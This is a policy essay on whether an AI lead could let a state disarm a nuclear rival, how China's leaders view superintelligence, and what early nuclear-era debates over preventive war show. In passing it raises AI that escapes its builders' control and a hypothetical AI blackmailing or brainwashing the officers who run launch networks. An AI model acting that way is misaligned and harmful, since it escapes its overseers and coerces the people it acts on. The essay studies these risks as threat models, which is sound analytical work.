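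The effect of cyberattacks is the hardest to judge. AI might find flaws in the networks that carry launch orders and use them to delay a response while other forces attacked the rival's weapons. Governments protect these networks by maintaining backup systems and keeping parts of the networks off the internet. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to retaliate even if its leaders had been killed.

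Missile defense has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads within about 30 minutes. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, but adding a decoy is often much cheaper than adding an interceptor. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon suggests that concern about American missile defense is part of the reason.

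None of these methods has to work perfectly if they are used together. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and missile defense stops 80% of the rest. Three warheads would get through. In the classic view of deterrence, losing three cities is still unacceptable, so the rival could still deter an attack. But supporters of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy describes as longstanding American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If leaders in Washington agreed with them, AI could make American threats more credible long before it could fully protect the United States from retaliation.

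### Fearon's argument and the replies to it

Fearon's main reason for confidence is that a disarming attack needs thousands of things to go right at once, and no government can rehearse it on the real target. For example, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed about 37% of the time. If AI made each step ten times less likely to fail, the attack would succeed about 90% of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could aim several weapons at each target, so the true odds could be better or worse. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate them reliably.

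Winter-Levy also thinks some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no rival can predict the choice without information about the toss. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

Fearon complains that people who expect AI to be decisive answer each countermeasure by imagining a new capability. If disconnecting a network would stop hacking, for example, they suppose that the AI could blackmail or brainwash the officers who run the network. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control a country's leaders, but says that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems. He adds that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody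 could safely trust even their own government with it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could not have foreseen rifles, and people may be just as unable to foresee what a superintelligence would use, so having countermeasures to known threats does not prove that a deterrent is safe.

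This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it does not make any particular failure likely. Humans already know some of the limits that a superintelligence would face, including how poorly most signals travel through seawater. The comparison also weakens the case for racing to build a superintelligence, since gorillas do not control humans. Rendall and his coauthors say that the real question is whether people would stay in control at all.

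A leader would also have to trust the AI system. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether he would believe it. A president might be more inclined to if he had seen the system be right about thousands of other things, but that record would not show how well it could detect Chinese decoys designed to fool it.

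*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) offers a more concrete reply to Fearon. It argues that deterrents have survived because defeating them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

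In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving would only make the two equal. He gives the defender the advantage by supposing that interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold saving. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, in which research and overhead make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from materials and manufacturing. But even equal costs would favor the richer country, which could outspend its rival.

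Speed is the other difficulty for Fearon, because countermeasures take time. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of the submarine's working life. A navy can replace its decoys much faster than its submarines, however. The scenario is also only an illustration, and they acknowledge that there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

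Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Both sides would face delays, since armed forces need time to test new equipment and train people to use it. The countermeasures to the best-understood threats are mostly cheap and familiar, so the United States seems unlikely to be able to disarm China during a seven-month lead. It might be able to if it had a ten-year lead and used it to build a vast number of satellites and interceptors.

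### The danger of an unfounded fear

China's leaders will act on what they believe about their deterrent, even if they are wrong. If they receive a warning of incoming missiles and trust their submarines to survive, they can wait to find out whether the warning is false, because they could still retaliate later. If they think American AI has found the submarines, they may fear that waiting would cost them the ability to retaliate. A false alarm is then much more dangerous, even though the submarines are as safe as before. Rendall and his coauthors warn that unjustified fears of this kind could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

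Even in peacetime, attempts to protect a nuclear deterrent can increase the risk of an accident. Goldstein and Salib think frightened governments might let more people order a launch, or set up systems that launch automatically. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, less time for decisions and more reliance on launching as soon as sensors indicate an attack. China, whose arsenal is already growing quickly, could take such steps before the United States had built anything that threatened it.

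Pimpale also notes that sabotaging the leader's AI would work only if done before the lead became overwhelming. A country that believed its deterrent was in danger would therefore be tempted to act on weak evidence. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in an intense crisis. But Chinese sabotage of an AI project would take much less nerve than a nuclear attack, and it could start such a crisis.

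The United States would find it hard to calm these fears because it could not easily prove that it had no secret way to track submarines, and Chinese crews might not notice being tracked. Washington can at least avoid adding to the fears, and Lalwani advises governments to choose their words carefully when they talk about racing for a wonder weapon.

### Power through wealth and influence

A country could also gain power from AI gradually, without trying to disarm its rival. CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

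- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control of AI
- downstream political effects

To turn AGI into power, the leader would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cost-effectively than the alternatives. According to the report, this conversion could sometimes be unworkable.

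Economic growth is the most obvious route, but wealth does not easily overcome a nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to coerce it. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and AI raised American growth to 20% a year while China grew at 5%, the American economy would be about 3.8 times as large after ten years. That would be an extraordinary change, but a far smaller advantage than the one over North Korea.

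Economic growth would matter more if the United States spent the added income on hardware that threatened China's deterrent. Over many years, the self-reinforcing economic lead that RAND describes could pay for the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale discusses. China would see the gap growing and have time to respond, but each response would cost a larger share of its income.

A state with superintelligence might bypass a rival's nuclear weapons by influencing what the rival's public believes. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, and they did not save the Communist Party. AI that could turn the Chinese public against its rulers might therefore frighten Beijing more than a new missile. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade large majorities to adopt one view, and expects AI propaganda mostly to increase skepticism and division. Winter-Levy adds that countries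 have had little success using sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear powers.

New weapons could still decide fights over less vital interests. Fearon guesses that AI would favor the defender on land, because attacking troops have to cross open ground while both sides get better at finding and hitting targets. A stronger army also doesn't always achieve its political goals. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that such limits will remain even if one side has wonder weapons, and that AGI could make some of them worse.

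The other two mechanisms could leave the leader weaker. An AI system that escaped control might damage the country that built it. Political effects could strengthen or weaken the leader. Mass unemployment, for example, might turn voters against the government that had won the race. China would gain from such setbacks without doing anything, as long as the harm did not spread there.

### What a six-month lag amounts to

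METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over six months, that is about 1.67 doublings, or a 3.2-fold increase. If the leader's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours, roughly the highest among public models, a model six months behind would have one of about 8.5 hours.

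At the same rate, the actual American lead of about seven months is a factor of 3.9. A 12-month lead would be a factor of ten, and a 24-month lead a factor of about 100. These figures assume that the follower improves as fast as the leader, and that it lags equally on METR's tasks and on the broader tests behind the seven-month estimate.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change either way would mean that time horizons grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. The time horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected both countries' models equally would not change the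 ratio between their time horizons.

But a 3.2-fold lead in time horizon does not imply a 3.2-fold lead in military power. METR mostly tests software tasks whose answers a computer can check, while war requires many judgments that nobody can check in time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the proposed evaluations useful. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, whereas a disarming attack would have to succeed almost every time against an enemy trying to prevent it.

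The ratio could also understate the advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps that look attractive until a planner thinks enough moves ahead. If the leader's AI could plan just far enough ahead to set such a trap and the follower's AI could not see it, even a small difference in ability could decide a battle. Nobody knows where these thresholds lie, so time horizons can't be converted into power at a fixed rate.

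### What would settle the question

Some of the evidence could come from studies of military research. Pruet and colleagues want large studies of how much the best models speed up science and technology. Fearon's confidence would look less justified if AI helped engineers turn an idea for a new undersea sensor into a working network in one year rather than ten, and more justified if they had many more ideas but still spent ten years on building and sea trials.

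Navies could also test new sensors on their own submarines. Tracking all of them for months, while their crews used decoys and tried to escape, would be strong evidence that submarines were no longer safe, whereas finding a few in calm water would prove little. Pimpale's argument depends on prices, so comparing the costs of interceptors and satellites with those of missiles and decoys should show by the mid-2030s whether he is right. Governments could also measure how quickly they can repair a flaw in a command network or deploy new decoys, since a deterrent can survive new threats if its owner adapts fast enough.

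No test could show that a complete disarming attack would work, and Beijing would see few of the test results that did exist. A navy would keep any success in tracking Chinese submarines secret, and would have little reason to admit failure. Thousands of new interceptors or radar satellites in orbit would be easy to see, so China would have some warning of them. But it might have no warning of software that could find its launchers in images the United States already had.

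## What China's leaders believe and how China has responded

China's leaders would have a strong reason to interfere with the American project only if they believed that superintelligence was coming soon and that the United States would use a monopoly on it against them. A government can want to lead the world in AI without believing either of these things.

### Official statements

Xi Jinping spoke at length about AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He asks how people will "get along with thinking machines" and says that AI must always remain under human control. But none of the four principles he proposes for the world mentions AGI or superintelligence.

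Xi comes closest to addressing American dominance when he says that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also objects to stretching the idea of national security too far, a complaint Chinese officials often make about the American chip controls. Both remarks are about being shut out. Fear of exclusion leads a country to build its own chips and look for other partners, but fear of conquest would give it reason to do much more. Xi sought partners by offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and promising 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system.

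Xi was speaking to foreigners, though. If he privately thought that an American superintelligence could end Communist Party rule, he probably wouldn't admit it at a conference in Shanghai. Plans written for Chinese officials are better evidence, because those officials have to carry them out.

In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the party's Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI. Yet the AI Plus plan of 2025, the most detailed account of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, goes a little further, with a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".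 Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, that the plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion.

The promise to "explore" is cautious, but American readers may still read too much into it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who promotes it may be thinking of a tool with many uses, like electricity, rather than a machine as capable as people.

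### Superintelligence at Alibaba

Chinese company heads are less guarded. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a speech about superintelligence at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full text. Wu said AGI "now appears inevitable" and called it only a beginning. He expects AI to pass through three stages: learning from human writing, acting in the world by using tools, and improving itself. He placed the AI of 2025 in the second stage. For the third, he said, AI would need raw data from the physical world instead of human summaries, and it would have to build its own training systems and redesign its own models.

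Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, was surprised to hear Wu talk about surpassing humans, which the heads of large Chinese companies had rarely discussed. According to Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, Wu went further six weeks later, telling another conference that AGI was already "a present reality".

A year after the Hangzhou speech, Alibaba (2026) announced that its model Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 rounds of self-improvement in a month of automated runs. The model designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed its own errors. Its score on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Li Xinma (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that no human took part in the 33 rounds, but that other training methods also contributed to the five-point gain. In a separate experiment, the model worked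 on a chip component for more than 60 hours and reduced the component's area by 42%. Wu described this kind of recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival should step in at the point of full recursion. Alibaba advertised a small recursion at a trade show. If Chinese leaders had seen recursion as a threat to the survival of states, they would probably have wanted less publicity. They may never have thought about it in those terms.

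Wu's vision is also commercial. In the 2025 speech he predicts that five or six giant cloud companies will supply the whole world with AI, so he expects several winners rather than one. He does not discuss American dominance or military power. Beijing Business Today's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) notes that by September 2026 his emphasis had shifted to a more practical point, that intelligence was becoming a commodity. In Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), he expects machine thinking to reach 1,000 times the human total. He puts it at less than 3% of that total today, so it would have to grow more than 33,000-fold. His company rents out computers and has an obvious interest in that forecast.

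Alibaba does not speak for the government, but Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked with it, as well as ByteDance and Z.ai, about limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China's leaders come to believe in superintelligence, they may well get the idea from their own companies rather than from an American essay.

### Is China racing?

Some researchers think the idea of a race is an American invention. Transformer traces how technology companies promoted it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind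 Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company had won a $249 million defense contract, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he coauthored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, draws the strongest conclusion. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article is not independent support for this claim, because it is based on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

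The lobbying history explains why Americans believe in a race, but companies can profit from true claims too, so China's conduct is better evidence of whether the race exists. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to build superintelligence would require. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, building the largest data center won't be enough to produce AGI.

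Some of this restraint may come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer chips and less money than their American rivals. She thinks spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. Getting more chips might change China's behavior if a shortage is holding it back, but would not if China doubts the value of superintelligence.

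On the other side of the dispute, CNAS finds that AGI is "moving up the priority list" in Beijing. Its August report examines Chinese policy from four perspectives and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. It also says that AGI does not yet guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never. This account is closer to Transformer's than the dispute suggests. Both describe a government that has noticed AGI but has not organized itself around it, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give AGI's rising priority.

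Remler argues that the party treats advanced AI as a means of political control, economic strength and military power. He quotes Xi's description of technology as "the main arena of international competition" and lists the laws under which any Chinese company can be made to help the intelligence services. This is good evidence that the party would exploit a superintelligence if it had one, but little evidence of whether it expects one, since it would want all three even if AI never got much better than it is now.

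On the evidence up to late 2026, China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies are aiming at superintelligence, but its government is not visibly racing to build it. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Xi's speech and the official plans show almost no trace of that fear today. But the estimate could still be about right, because it is about a future in which American success is close, and by then Chinese leaders would have seen much more.

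Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may change Chinese leaders' minds. The policy analyst Samm Sacks was at the Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

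China's leaders also have reasons to fear American AI that do not depend on superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that Anthropic's Mythos worried them because it showed how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. Remler describes Chinese military writers who argued in 2023 that Western models carry Western political values and could subtly influence their users. When Hu Xijin called for retaliation against any American strike on Chinese data centers, he was angry at the idea of bombing Chinese territory, which would be an act of war whatever the buildings contained. Beijing could therefore react strongly to an American lead without accepting Aschenbrenner's view of its consequences.

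### Chips, open models and copying

Much of what China has done since the American lead became obvious continues earlier plans. The first US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the following month help to separate China's responses from those older plans.

China would have made its own AI chips even without the controls, since Alibaba founded its chip company, T-Head, in 2018 and Xi was already calling for technological self-reliance. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had preferred Nvidia. By April 2026 T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips, according to National Business Daily's *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (2026), and it plans to sell a stronger one, the V900, from early 2027. Chinese state television has compared a T-Head processor to Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, so 560,000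 of them would do the work of far fewer top Nvidia chips.

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years, and it had spent half of that by the middle of 2026. It wants more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, compared with the five or six that Goldman Sachs estimates it has now. These plans suggest that Alibaba expects enormous demand for AI. They extend well past the date by which many American executives expect superintelligence.

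Beijing's treatment of American chips reveals more about its leaders' expectations than Alibaba's budget does. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that expected superintelligence within three years would want every chip it could get. Beijing instead gave up some computing power to help its own chipmakers in the long run, and perhaps also because it feared hidden flaws in American hardware. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has let Nvidia ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

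Open-weight releases are partly a response to the American lead. A company whose models are months behind the best will struggle to charge as much for them, but it can attract users by releasing them for free. Wu said in 2025 that Alibaba wanted Qwen to become "the 'Android' of the AI era", and by then developers had downloaded its models more than 600 million times. He hoped to make money from the cloud computing those users would need. Remler sees a political benefit as well, since countries that build on Chinese models come to depend on them. But a government that wanted to monopolize superintelligence would probably not let at least seven developers publish models that anyone, including Americans, can take.

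Copying depends on the American lead, because there has to be something better to copy. Anthropic alleges 44.8 million fraudulent exchanges with Claude, which a lagging company might have carried out for money without any instruction from Beijing. Remler treats distillation and the use of banned chips as parts of a wider effort by the party to gain an advantage at every stage of the AI industry. Both explanations could be true. The theft of industrial secrets is much older than the present contest. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China, but he had also been setting up his own business there.

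### Controls on minerals and technology

China's restrictions on minerals are its clearest retaliation. In July 2023, nine months after the first American chip controls, China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, Beijing banned sales of both to the United States. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs. That October it announced that it would require case-by-case approval to export rare earths for use in the most advanced chips and in AI research with military potential, but it suspended the new rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

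China imposed these measures in response to chip controls and tariffs, and they have nothing directly to do with superintelligence. But they give China a way to slow American AI without hacking or bombing anything, an option that the debate over sabotage tends to neglect. However, a manufacturer with a stockpile can carry on for months, so a shortage that began during an intelligence explosion might come too late to matter.

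The newest controls would apply to AI itself. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, with 14 banned from export and 26 exportable only with permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them involve AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, central government work or critical information networks.

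Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne reports that technology already public through open releases or academic papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public had until November 15 to comment on the draft. Within a week, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

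Chinese accounts of the revision's purpose differ in tone. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not directed at any country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) calls it a clear signal of China's resolve to protect its security and core technologies. The solar entries support the first description. Beijing had also already added recommendation algorithms to its export control list in August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. Beijing would therefore probably have added some of the AI entries whatever American laboratories had built.

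Other parts look like a reaction to recent models. The ministry said it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own, and Mythos had shown that year what such systems could do. The draft also came four months after Washington used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. But Washington cut off access to finished products, while Beijing would leave that access open and restrict transfers of the underlying technology.

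The bans and licenses would protect China's technology from foreigners, but they would not slow an American project. This is what one would expect if the government thinks its technology is now worth protecting. Global Times quotes Chinese analysts making a similar point, that China used to import technology and now exports it as well. The draft would also make it easier to stop open releases later, if Beijing decided that a future model was too valuable to give away.

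### Military AI and nuclear weapons

The Chinese armed forces were working on AI well before ChatGPT. In 2017 the government made it a national priority to adapt civilian technology for military use, and the army's plans for "intelligentized" war depend on machines that help commanders decide faster. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) examine how quickly the Chinese military is adopting AI in *China's AI Arsenal*. Their research center at Georgetown University has studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024 and reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war, whose authors expect technical obstacles to keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. China would have pursued these programs without an American lead, as any country with a large army would, but better American models give it more reason to hurry.

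The nuclear buildup also has older causes. America's missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons, along with the possibility of a war over Taiwan, are enough to explain it. In the summer of 2021, more than a year before the chip controls and ChatGPT, American researchers found roughly 300 new missile silos in satellite images of China's deserts. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 by mid-2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

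Whatever the motive, the new warheads would help against an AI-assisted attack. If a surprise attack and missile defense together stopped 99% of China's weapons, two warheads would get through from an arsenal of 200, and ten from an arsenal of 1,000. China may be unintentionally preparing for American superintelligence, and its leaders can remain relaxed about AI for somewhat longer.

### Signs of a change of view

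The best evidence that Beijing had come to expect superintelligence would be an order to pool the country's AI chips in a single project. The order would take away machines that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies use to serve their customers, and it would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial policy. Foreigners might first notice a sudden slowdown in Chinese products, or leading researchers leaving their companies for undisclosed jobs. A rush to buy American chips would also be evidence if Beijing had until then been telling companies to avoid them.

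An end to open-weight releases would be a more ambiguous sign. Chinese companies might close their models to make money, and the government might close them to keep hacking tools out of foreign hands. It would be a stronger sign if researchers also stopped publishing their methods and needed permission to travel.

Changes in official language would matter if they were specific. A plan that replaced the promise to "explore" AGI with a deadline and a budget would show that Beijing wanted it. Beijing would show that it feared an American monopoly if it began to say that another country's superintelligence project threatened China's "core interests". The party uses that phrase for sovereignty, security and development, on which it does not bargain, and most often for Taiwan, so Washington should take such a statement as a warning that China might use force. A demand in the talks with Washington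 for limits on training, and not only for better communication about accidents, would be a milder sign of the same fear.

Military preparations would be the most worrying sign and the hardest to interpret. China might move its data centers underground or put more of its missiles on alert, and American analysts would have to decide whether the reason was AI or Taiwan. A frightened leadership would also have good reason to keep quiet while it prepared. Washington would then learn more from reports of where China's chips and best engineers were going than from Xi's public speeches.

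## What states did when a rival was gaining the bomb

Several governments have watched a rival approach the atomic bomb and had to decide whether to attack while they could or live with a stronger enemy. No government has yet watched a rival approach superintelligence. The nuclear cases are few and differ from the AI contest in important ways, but they show what leaders did when they expected power to shift against them.

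### Why a state might fight early

War is costly for both sides, so they could in principle do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome a war would produce. James Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states may still fail to reach it because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a believable promise to keep the deal.

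Fearon argues that a rival's growth does not by itself cause a preventive war. If a rising state could bind itself never to exploit its future strength, its neighbors could let it grow. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why it usually cannot. The stronger state could use force now to secure a large share of whatever the two are disputing, so to avoid war the weaker state has to promise it at least as much over time. Once the weaker state becomes strong, it will want to break that promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it certainly will. The other state can foresee this and may fight while it still has the advantage.

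An invented example shows why the size of the shift in power matters. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 units of income a year for two years. A war in either year would cost each side 10 units and give the winner all the remaining income. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning in the first year, so war then is worth 150 units to it. If it waits a year, its chance falls to 30%. The rising state could then expect to gain 60 units by fighting, so it would leave its rival no more than 40. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 units in the first year, peace would be worth at most 140 to the declining state, which would do better to fight. If the declining state's chance fell only to 60%, peace could be worth up to 170, and the two could make a deal.

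An intelligence explosion would be a large and fast shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's explanations for war, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. In the theory, however, the declining state can win something by fighting now. China could delay an American project, but it could not permanently secure its position by going to war with a nuclear power.

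Secrecy makes preventive war more likely. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by *Political Violence at a Glance*, introduces a paper by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large, fast shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision, its threat to attack can deter the buildup, and there is no war. If the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. MAIM relies on the first case, since it assumes that rivals can see a dangerous AI project in time to threaten it.

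### When an attack would pay

A simple rule, which generalizes the earlier calculation about Beijing, can help compare the cases, though it is only an illustration. Let independence have a value of 1 to a state and subjugation 0. If the state does nothing, it faces subjugation with probability *d*. An attack would prevent this with probability *s* but would harm the state by *k*. The state's expected value is 1 − *d* if it does not attack and 1 − *d*(1 − *s*) − *k* if it does. Attacking is therefore better only if *s* × *d* is greater than *k*.

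If *d* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.5, the state should not attack if the cost is more than 0.35. The limit changes a good deal with both probabilities:

| Chance of subjugation (*d*) | Attack works 20% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises *k*. Suppose that the money, lives and trade lost in an attack would come to 0.05 even if the victim did not use nuclear weapons. With a limit of 0.35, that leaves 0.30 for the nuclear risk. A leader who thinks nuclear war would be as bad as subjugation could then accept a 30% chance of it, while one who thinks it would be three times as bad could accept only 10%.

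An attack can also make the victim more hostile. If a failed attack raised the chance of subjugation from 0.7 to 0.9, attacking would reduce the overall chance only to 0.45, and the limit would fall from 0.35 to 0.25. An attack that only delays the rival counts as a success only if the extra time changes the outcome. Leaders' advisers argued about these same three quantities, though leaders do not calculate like this.

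### The American monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) documents support for the idea inside the American government. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive action would be the only generally effective defense against atomic attack. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman, they drew his attention to the paragraphs on striking first and did not argue against them.

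The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work. But preventive war never became policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs, which Gentile quotes, that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its Air War College after he publicly recommended a preventive war.

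The military case for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb was weak. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs estimated in the Harmon Report that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. The attacks would not defeat the Soviet Union, and they might unite its people behind the war. The Soviet army could meanwhile overrun most of Western Europe, a threat that in effect protected the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb.

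By April 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but the United States was still far ahead. That month, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper, considered war as one of four courses open to the United States and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and that a long war would devastate Western Europe. Responsibility for a surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and their allies would doubt that the war was just. The paper added that Washington was not prepared to force Moscow into agreements by threatening to use its atomic superiority.

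*Historical Trends on Preemption* calls this moral aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason for American restraint. It is hard to be sure, because the planners did not expect an attack to work, so Truman never had to choose between his conscience and an easy victory. A president who could use AI to disarm a rival quickly and with almost no bloodshed might face that choice.

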